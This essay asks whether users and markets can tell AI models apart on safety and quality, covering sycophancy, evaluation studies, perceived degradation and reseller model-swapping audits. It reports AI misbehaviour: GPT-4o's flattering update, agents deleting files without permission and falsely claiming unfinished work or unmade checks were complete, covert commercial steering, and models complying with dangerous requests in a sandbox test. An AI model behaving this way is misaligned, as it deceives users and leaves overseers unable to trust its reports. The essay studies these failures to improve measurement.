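At three conversations a day with each model, reaching 700 takes nearly eight months, and there is still a 46% chance that neither has failed. The less safe model will fail first about ten times out of eleven. But one model would fail first even if the two were equally safe, so a careful user would want more evidence. The user would need about 9,000 conversations with each model to have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). That would take more than eight years, and the companies would have replaced both models long before then.

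This estimate assumes that the user recognises every harmful answer and never objects to a harmless one. If they recognise only one harmful answer in five, they need five times as many conversations. False alarms increase that number even more. A user who recognises every harmful answer but objects to 1% of harmless ones would object to 1.10% of the less safe model's answers and 1.01% of the safer model's. They would need about 160,000 conversations with each model to tell the two apart.

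A company with a million conversations a day would expect about 1,000 harmful answers a day from the less safe model and 100 from the safer one. It could measure this difference quickly if it had a reliable way to recognise harmful answers.

Harmful answers are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Someone who only uses a chatbot to convert recipes may never get one, while someone who discusses a delusion with it every night may get dozens and will probably struggle to recognise them as harmful.

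### When people compare models' safety

When asked to compare two models' safety, ordinary people mostly rate them as tied. *UNPACKING HUMAN PREFERENCE FOR LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which Prolific recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six.

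Participants then said which model was better, or called a tie, on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of interaction, "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and the overall winner. They called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% on the overall winner. Ties on task performance ranged from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest.

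The software deliberately paired models that seemed evenly matched, which probably produced extra ties on every dimension. That can't explain the gap between 10% and 65%, because the same people judged the same conversations.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become about equally safe, or safety may be hard to assess in this kind of conversation. They lean towards the second, because people who choose their own topics don't consistently bring up situations that test a model's safety. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information. Common topics included sport and cooking, which give a model few opportunities to manipulate anyone.

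Suppose people called a tie on safety in 35% of the conversations that had something to judge, about the same rate as for task performance, and in all of the conversations that didn't. The overall 65% tie rate on safety would then imply that about 46% of conversations had nothing to judge.

The wording may also have contributed, because "Trust, Ethics & Safety" covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. A participant who found one model more reliable but saw no ethical difference could reasonably have called a tie.

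The votes that weren't ties offer a partial check. Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν),

where η reflects how far apart the two models are on a dimension and ν reflects how readily people call a tie on it. For two equal models, a 65% tie rate corresponds to a ν of about 3.7, and a 10% rate to about 0.2. Whatever the value of ν, the better model should win the decisive votes by e^(2η) to 1. If the models really were equally safe, those votes should split about evenly. If the models differed but people were reluctant to commit themselves, the decisive votes should consistently favour the same models.

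A lopsided split still wouldn't prove that people had noticed a difference in safety, because someone who liked a model overall may have given it the safety vote too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five dimensions, perhaps because people voted this way or because the model is good. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on fluidity but 12th on trust, ethics and safety, so at least some people seem to have judged safety separately from fluidity. Prolific has published the data, and an analyst could investigate this by starting with the participants who named one model the overall winner and the other the safer one.

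A better experiment would combine ordinary chats with conversations designed to elicit misbehavior. For example, the user might ask the model to confirm that a worrying lump is harmless, or to praise a business plan that is bound to fail. Specialists would grade both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experiment would also need pairs of answers from a single model as a control.

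If specialists rarely found a difference in either type of conversation, that would support the view that the models are about equally safe. If specialists found clear differences but participants chose a tie as often as on the single-model pairs, safety would be hard for lay people to assess. If participants chose a tie less often only in the designed conversations, ordinary chats would contain too little evidence for them to judge safety. About 130 pairs of each type would be enough to detect a fall in ties from 65% to 50%.

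Some evidence suggests that people can judge safety when a scenario is designed to reveal it. *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations* is a leaderboard that tests models on 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and resisting manipulation. When 50 people rated answers to its scenarios, their ratings agreed closely with those of an AI judge (r = 0.84). But the scenarios showed raters the relevant behaviour directly, and users would probably find the same fault harder to notice in their own conversations. The people and the AI judge could also have missed the same problems.

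### When the less safe model is more pleasant

Users may notice that one model flatters them more than another and prefer it, even though it is less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the update. Automated test results also looked mostly good, but none of the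 tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable signals from users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

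The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

It would therefore be wrong to say that users noticed nothing. An average can look favourable even when some people strongly dislike a change. If 95% of users chose the new version in 55% of comparisons, and the other 5% chose it in only 10%, it would still win 52.8% of comparisons overall. Users may also tire of flattery after a few days, which a click on a single answer can't capture. OpenAI's account includes too few figures to show how much either effect mattered.

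Controlled experiments have since found that people favour flattering models even when the flattery affects their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on conflicts with other people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

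Participants who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet participants rated the flattering and less flattering versions as about equally objective, which suggests that they took the flattery for a fair assessment.

Each participant saw only one kind of model, so the experiments don't show whether people would have recognised the flattery if they had seen both answers. In some of the real conflicts, the participant may have been right, and a model that said so would not have been flattering them. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who measures safety by user satisfaction, because people had more trust in the version that made them less willing to put things right.

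A slight preference for flattery can help the worse model in a vote. Suppose one model flatters users in 50% of its conversations and another in 20%, and users choose the flattering answer 60% of the time when only one answer flatters them. The more flattering model would win 53% of the votes.

In food tests, people do much better when the tester names the quality to look for, so users who can't tell which answer is safer may still be able to tell which one flatters them more. Users who click a thumbs-up button aren't asked about either quality, but a tester could ask about both, using the same pairs of answers.

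### Hidden advertising and steering

A chatbot can also serve someone other than its user without writing anything false. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the chatbot recommends one that is clean and central. The chatbot's owner earns a commission from that hotel, so the model recommends it in 40% of such conversations instead of 20%. The traveller can't detect this bias from one answer. An auditor could detect it by comparing about 60 answers from this model with about 60 from a version without the bias.

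*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice advertisements placed within a chatbot's answers. Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertising, labelled targeted advertising, or unlabelled targeted advertising. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only about 60 people, but the participants' reaction to the disclosure suggests that their high ratings depended on not knowing about the advertising.

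An opinionated model can also influence people without their noticing its bias. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a later survey, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. The assistant ran on an older model that only suggested text as people typed, so the result may not apply to a long conversation with a current chatbot.

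These experiments mostly asked whether people noticed advertising or bias in the one chatbot they had used. To measure d′, a tester would also need to know how often people suspect an honest chatbot.

### Measuring safety without votes

Evaluators can check whether an agent deleted files without permission by comparing the user's instructions with the record of the agent's actions, without relying on users' opinions. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that tracks such failures across 27 models, using 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting something to the wrong source or person) and deceptive completion, such as claiming that unfinished work is done.

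GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and scores improved from one generation to the next. But Arena also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never made, both of which Ana's agent did.

Safety needs its own index because the signals that Arena first used to rank agents can miss harm. In June 2026, Arena scored agents on five signals. Three depended on the user's reactions: whether they marked the task a success, praised the result more than they complained, and accepted the agent's corrections. The other two came from the session's technical record and measured how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. Ana's session would have counted as a success on the first signal because she approved the result, and on the second if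 she had also thanked the agent. Neither technical signal would have caught the missing photos, because the delete command worked.

Arena's analysis of agent sessions describes a similar failure, called "bluffing", in which an agent presents the whole job as complete when it could have told the user that part of it was unfinished. Agents usually complete every part of a request that has several. When they fall short, they typically leave one part unfinished, and more rarely they bluff about it.

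To compare agents, Arena assigns models to sessions at random and gives each session a score, *Y*, on each signal. A model's effect is

average *Y* with that model − average *Y* across all models,

with the models normally weighted equally in the second average. Arena then gives more weight to recent sessions and averages the results for the different signals. A safety measure could work the same way, with *Y* equal to 1 if the agent took an unauthorised action and 0 if it didn't. Random assignment matters because people who choose a model themselves may also give it different work. If reckless users preferred one model, for example, it might delete more files only because they gave it riskier jobs.

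The index covers 90,000 sessions and 27 models, an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. That is enough to distinguish a model that fails in 3% of sessions from one that fails in 2%, but far too few to distinguish the models in the rarity example. The less safe one would fail about three times on average and the safer one probably not at all, and the chance of a statistically significant difference would be less than one in five. Arena can collect more sessions, since it recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week earlier in the year.

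Recognising the failures is harder. An agent's permission to delete a file may depend on a remark the user made an hour earlier, and a person can't read 90,000 records that carefully. Language models can read them that carefully, but Arena has found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That finding is about preferences, and a judge that has to identify a specific deleted file has less opportunity for favouritism. It would still be wise to have people check a sample of the verdicts, including sessions in which the judge found nothing wrong.

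A company can also give models many requests that are likely to cause rare events, rather than wait for them to happen. The Chinese news report *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a test in which Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models tried each request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether the fifteen had helped.

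On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. These models, at least, had not converged on the same level of safety, though they are newer than the ones in HUMAINE and the test measures a different kind of safety. Arena calls the test a preview and has not yet run it on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

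Users would rarely see even this gap in ordinary conversations. If about one conversation in 245 contains a dangerous request, as Arena's selection implies, the safest and least safe of these models would differ in only about one conversation in 600. The users who saw the difference would be those who had asked for help with something like fraud, and they might well rate the less safe model favorably.

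Across five runs of each request, M3.1 Flash complied repeatedly with some requests and never with others. It complied at least once with 68.3% of them, but the figure would have been about 95% if every request had been equally likely to succeed on each run. A user's impression of a model's safety would therefore depend heavily on what they asked.

In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action towards the request before refusing it. Someone who read only the final refusal would think the model had behaved safely.

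Tests of refusals still leave out much of what ordinary users encounter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The first version covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as attacks on computer systems and threats to children. It leaves flattery, deception and manipulative design for later versions, partly because the right response in those areas is often a matter of judgment.

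## Whether users notice when a model in service changes

Companies often change a chatbot after release without changing its name. They may retrain the model, edit its standing instructions or move it to different hardware. Users can't see any of this, but they often complain that a model "got dumber".

These complaints resemble a same–different test in which users compare the current model with their memory of the earlier one. A complaint after a real decline is a hit, and silence after one is a miss. A complaint when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Hits mean little until we know how common false alarms are, because a user who complains every week will also complain in the week the model gets worse.

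Bad luck alone can cause false alarms. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of a person's tasks, and they give it ten a week. In any given week, there is about a 3% chance that at least half will fail. Among a million such users, about 33,000 would see that many failures in a week even though the model hasn't changed.

A poll can't separate these people from those who noticed a real decline. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% weren't sure, and 5.6% didn't use it. Those answers account for all the votes, so the poll apparently had no option for saying Gemini had improved. The voters also chose to take part, and nobody checked whether Gemini had changed.

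### Votes on models that stayed the same

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines how people's judgments of unchanged models shift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu started with about 1.8 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions. These were either dated versions that a company had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with downloadable weights. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, which can point to a new model at any time. Voters weren't told which models they were comparing, so they couldn't be reacting to news about those models.

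"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between the two periods in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed from January to August 2024. The stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes that year, a d′ of about 0.6, and the 95% interval for the change in this share was within 1.9 points in either direction. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but that result comes from far fewer votes on a small set of early models.

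A simple model explains how one measure can move without the other. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q_A* and *q_B*, and calls both bad if

max(q_A, q_B) < r,

where *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If *r* rises, the voter rejects more pairs, but the better answer is still the better one. For two equally good models whose answers vary independently, the chance of a "both are bad" vote is Φ(r)², with *r* measured from the average quality in units of noise. Going from 15.5% to 23.3% then takes a rise in *r* of about 0.23. That has the same effect as both models losing about 45 points on Arena's scale, and it happened in a little over five months. The true shift would be larger if some requests defeat both models at once.

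The share also rose within individual voters, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared on Arena over at least a month. People who arrived later also started out harsher, with the share among first recorded votes rising by 1.25 points per month of arrival. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so their standards seem to have risen gradually.

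Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" was 19.4% in the earlier month and 20.6% in the later one. If users' standards rise as fast as models improve, a model that stays the same will seem to be getting worse.

### How firmly the data point to the voters

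Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether harder requests, server changes or a new page layout could also explain the rise in rejections. After they adjusted for the language and content of the request, including seven tags for its difficulty, rejections still rose by 1.63 points a month. For easy English requests with no follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points a month. When they compared votes only within the periods between changes to Arena's page, it was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on how many changes they counted. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in all but one.

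The requests are still the weakest point, because the log doesn't contain their text. As people learn what models can do, their requests may change in ways the tags don't capture, such as from routine proofs to trickier ones. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. If a full description of the requests could explain 23%, and the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, changes in the unrecorded features could account for the whole trend. That is plausible, since whether both answers fail must depend a lot on the question.

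A model's settings can also change while the model itself stays the same. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight kept a stable answer length, and answers from the larger Llama 3 grew by about 6% a month. In comparisons between models with stable lengths, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month, about two-thirds of the main estimate. So changes in settings may have contributed to the rise, but probably didn't cause most of it.

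The data also don't show why voters became harsher. They may have wanted better answers or become better at spotting flaws. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so the analysis can't separate the effect of exposure to better models from that of anything else that grew over those months. The identifiers come from network addresses, which several people can share. Nobody asked these voters whether a model had declined. The study shows how false alarms could arise, but it doesn't measure what share of complaints are false.

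### Real changes under the same name

Some complaints follow real changes. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. A later version of the work, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, tested whether GPT-4 could tell primes from composite numbers and found a fall from 84% to 51%.

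These figures show that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it became worse at mathematics. A model that called nearly every number composite would score close to zero on a list of primes and about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 being less willing to follow a request to reason step by step. The service did get worse for users whose prompts relied on that request. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, so a new version can be better or worse depending on the task.

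Users were also right that Claude had got worse in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes a bug that degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and a second that affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later disclosed a third. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, requests went to the wrong servers, answers contained odd characters or broken code, and a system picked lower-quality responses too often.

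One user complained of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions, the works" (*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025)). But Anthropic didn't publicly confirm the problem until September 9, five weeks after the first bug began. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the early reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

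The number of affected requests makes this delay easier to understand. The first bug initially hit about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to a condensed copy of the postmortem. In the worst hour, the figure was 16% (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)). Suppose users complain about 10% of degraded answers and 1% of normal ones:

| Degraded answers | Complaints per 10,000 answers | Share of complaints about degraded answers |
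|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% |
| 0.8% | 107 | 7% |
| 16% | 244 | 66% |

When a bug affects 0.8% of answers, complaints rise by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for normal weekly variation, and 93% of all complaints are about answers the bug did not affect. Users as a group can therefore be right that something is wrong, even if most of those complaining are mistaken about their own answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

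In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What people or tests found |
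|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | One of the company's tests showed a 3% drop |

The tool displayed a message explaining the first change, so this wasn't a blind test. Some people may have noticed worse answers, and others may have reacted to the word "medium". Anthropic's tests had found only slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting.

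The bug is better evidence that users can notice a hidden change, because Anthropic didn't know about it either. The company had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the tool cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described behavior that fits this fault. They also reported reaching their usage limits faster, which Anthropic believes had the same cause.

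The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find it, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The three changes also affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

It is less clear whether anyone noticed the third change by itself. If the 3% decline means three percentage points, the change would cause about one extra failure in 33 tasks. Anthropic found the decline by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and rerunning a broader set of tests. An earlier set had shown no decline in several weeks of testing.

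### A search that found no single cause

In autumn 2025, OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its rival programming tool. Its own usage and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble, but a group of engineers spent a week looking for causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that they found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarizes conversations that get too long and continues from the summary. In tests, performance fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions included them. A person who had started to hold longer conversations would therefore have received worse answers even if OpenAI had changed nothing,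 and would have been wrong to blame a change in the model.

OpenAI's search also missed a fault that *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, developer johnzfitch's own account, dates to a version of Codex released on October 1. The fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings on October 31, and johnzfitch reported its cause, with benchmarks, the following January. The fault can't explain complaints from September, but it shows that a complaint can be valid even when the provider fails to find a cause.

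Providers can also confirm a fault quickly. On May 15, 2026, the head of Codex acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse in the tool for two days because of a pair of bugs, and the next day he said they were fixed (aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*).

Changes that users miss are much harder to count than changes they notice. When a company makes a model slightly worse and nobody complains, it has little reason to investigate or publish an account. The known cases therefore make users look more perceptive than they are.

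### When the manner changes

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users objected almost at once, saying that GPT-5 was colder and that they missed GPT-4o's personality. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back.

A change in manner is easier to notice than a change in ability because it appears in every answer. If only one request in twenty reveals a difference in ability, a user who sends ten requests has a 60% chance of seeing no such difference, even though all ten answers would have the new tone. Someone who had chatted with GPT-4o every day also remembered well how it sounded, but probably had no record of how often it had been right.

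Still, OpenAI had announced the switch, so the protest wasn't a blind test. People may resent losing a product they chose even if they couldn't tell it from its replacement. The slight majority for GPT-5 on the blind comparison site doesn't prove the protesters wrong, because the site's short, unformatted answers left out some of what they missed. Users can also notice that a model has become less warm and wrongly conclude that it has become less capable.

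A stronger model can also annoy people for reasons other than tone. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz considers the model highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the model's launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

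### How a provider can separate the causes

A complaint is most useful to a provider when it describes a symptom. "It switched to Korean halfway through a sentence" gives an engineer something to search for. OpenAI extended its feedback command so that it could trace a report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. A complaint such as "It got dumber" could reflect a bug, a colder tone, a harder task, bad luck or higher expectations from the user, and counting such complaints doesn't show which.

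A company can remove the effect of users' rising standards by comparing its model with models that haven't changed. In the Arena votes, "both are bad" became significantly more common for 17 of 18 frequently judged models, so a company watching any one of those 17 would probably have concluded that it had declined. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

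A provider could do the same with its own product:

change in the service = change in the product's ratings − change in the reference model's ratings.

If users reject 10% of the product's answers in March and 14% in June, while rejections of the reference model rise from 10% to 13%, only one of the four percentage points comes from the product. The two groups of users need to be similar, and they shouldn't know which model they have.

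But a reference model may share the product's faults if it runs on the same servers, as the Claude bugs show. It would then decline too, and the subtraction would hide the problem. Saved answers avoid this because they don't change. If people rate the same saved answers lower in June than in March, their standards have risen. If ratings of the saved answers stay the same but ratings of the reference model's new answers fall, the requests have become harder or the servers have a problem.

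A daily benchmark doesn't use users' opinions, but it needs many questions to detect a small fault. For a model that normally gets 80% of answers right, the table shows how many answers a provider needs for an 80% chance of detecting a decline (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). In the first and last rows, every degraded answer is assumed to be wrong.

| Fault | New success rate | Answers needed |
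|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of answers degraded | 79.4% | about 24,000 |
| Three-point drop | 77% | about 1,140 |
| 16% of answers degraded | 67.2% | about 70 |

With 100 questions a day, the provider would find the largest fault within a day, the three-point drop in under two weeks, and the smallest in about eight months. It would also get a false alarm about once every 20 days if it applied the 5% test to each day's results.

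The benchmark must also use the product as customers do. The Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour's pause, so a benchmark that ran without a break would never have triggered it. Anthropic's staff often weren't using the public version. The company has since promised that more of them will, and OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup during its investigation.

If a provider still has the old version, it can run both versions on the same new requests and show people the answers in pairs, without saying which version produced which. Users' rising standards should have little effect on this comparison, since Arena's voters kept choosing the stronger model about as often even while rejecting more answers.

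Users rarely have access to the old version, but they can save 20 difficult requests with checkable answers and repeat them when they suspect a change. This would also help them notice if a seller had substituted a much cheaper model. If the original model gets 80% right on average, a score of 12 or lower would be good evidence of a decline. A model that had fallen to 50% would score that low about 87% of the time, but one that had fallen to 75% would do so only about 10% of the time.

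## What user choices and prices reveal about model quality

When buyers can't tell a strong model from a weak one, a seller can charge for the strong model and supply the weak one. Buyers of used cars, repairs and medicine face the same problem, which economists have studied since the 1970s. Their research helps explain when sales and prices indicate quality and when they mostly reflect things buyers can see, such as the brand.

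### What a buyer can learn, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may not be able to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part on the bill.

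A language model can be any of these, depending on what the buyer wants from it. Buyers can check its price on the website before they use it. Casual chat is an experience good, because a few conversations show whether the user likes the tone. Code is an experience good if it crashes and a credence good if it runs but has a security hole. Medical advice is mostly a credence good, since a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. Safety is too, because failures are rare and often hidden.

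Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how such ignorance can destroy a market. Suppose a month's access to a strong model is worth $12 to a buyer and costs a reseller $9, while a weak model is worth $2 and costs 45 cents. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and who think half the resellers are honest, will pay at most $7. That doesn't cover an honest reseller's costs, so the honest ones leave, and buyers who realise this will pay only $2. Nobody then sells the strong model, even though buyers would have paid more than it cost. In this example, honest resellers stay only if buyers believe that at least 70% of resellers are honest.

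A reseller of AI models can choose a different model for every request, so its business is more like a garage's than a used-car dealer's, who can sell only the cars on the lot. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe customers' worries that experts will charge them for a service they didn't get or sell them one they didn't need. A chatbot customer could pay for a strong model and get a weak one, or pay for minutes of unnecessary reasoning about a recipe.

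### A reseller's sum

Resellers can be strongly tempted to serve a cheaper model than the one they sell. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at a twentieth of the price of GPT-6 Sol. If a reseller charged each customer $10 a month for Sol, paid OpenAI $9 of it, and lost 5% of its customers each month for reasons unrelated to the model, it would earn an average of $1 / 0.05 = $20 from each customer in total.

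If it secretly serves Luna for 45 cents, its monthly profit per customer rises to $9.55. Let *q* be the extra share of customers who notice each month and leave. The reseller then earns

$9.55 / (0.05 + q)

per customer. At a *q* of 5%, that comes to $95.50, nearly five times the honest profit. Honesty pays better only if about 43% or more of the remaining customers notice and leave every month.

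A few observant customers can still protect the others by publishing what they find. If one of them tests the service in the first month and everybody leaves after seeing the result, the reseller has earned only $9.55 per customer and would have earned more by being honest. But this protection fails if the reseller can start again under a new name, or if it can recognise the testers and give only them the real model.

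### How a test detects what a user cannot

Miao and colleagues' test asks a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, over and over. Models have favourites. Suppose the real model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, while the suspect service picks it in 20 of 50. A single 7 tells a user almost nothing, since both give it often. To judge all the replies together, the test adds up

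(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

over every possible answer from both services, where the expected counts assume that the two have the same habits. Here the total is 7.9, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

The full test uses five such questions, some of which may not separate a given pair of models. It therefore combines the five p-values in a way that gives small ones far more weight:

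T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], and combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

If one question gives 0.005 and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the combined value is 0.025, so the one good question is enough.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing one of 16 models off as another. With 250 requests per audit, the test caught nearly all of the swaps. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, excluding the cost of collecting the real model's replies. But the test wrongly flags about one honest service in 20, so if only a tenth of services cheat, nearly a third of those it flags will be honest. A second audit would clear most of these honest services. A service can also fail because it added hidden instructions or changed a setting, which the test can't distinguish from a swap.

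An earlier test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, works on ordinary prose. It has two services continue the same passages several times and counts the positions at which two continuations match. It then calculates

average match within the first service + average match within the second − 2 × average match between them.

If two services run the same model, continuations from different services match as often as continuations from one service, and the result is close to zero. The comparisons within a service serve the same purpose as same-model pairs in a test with people. The test shuffles the continuations between the two services and recalculates the result to find out how large a result chance can produce.

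Small changes to a model are harder to detect. Quantization, a common way to save money, stores a model's parameters less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell a quantized model's answers from the original's, using 10,000 examples of each. The programs were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of program distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. A casual reader would probably not notice differences that these programs missed. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because it can rarely report its own precision and a seller can instruct it to give a false name.

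The right question can expose quantization, though. In an experiment with a very small model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that 42% of replies revealed the 4-bit version when the question allowed widely varying answers. When the answers were more predictable, only 6% did, about the same as the false-alarm rate. If a seller uses the 4-bit version for a tenth of requests, an auditor needs to ask the first kind of question about 72 times to detect it.

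### What the audits found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could have this effect. A different answer isn't always worse, and a bug could explain some of the differences, but some services differed from the original as much as an entirely different model would.

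Unofficial resellers of closed models are popular where the official service is expensive or unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by conferences or journals. They tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. Eleven of the 24 services failed to match the advertised model, and three more matched it poorly. In a trial with known models, the same method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, a rate that would produce about one false alarm among 24 honest services.

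A service could pass the identity test and still give much worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly through the official service but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Something other than a simple model swap may have caused the drop, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish what.

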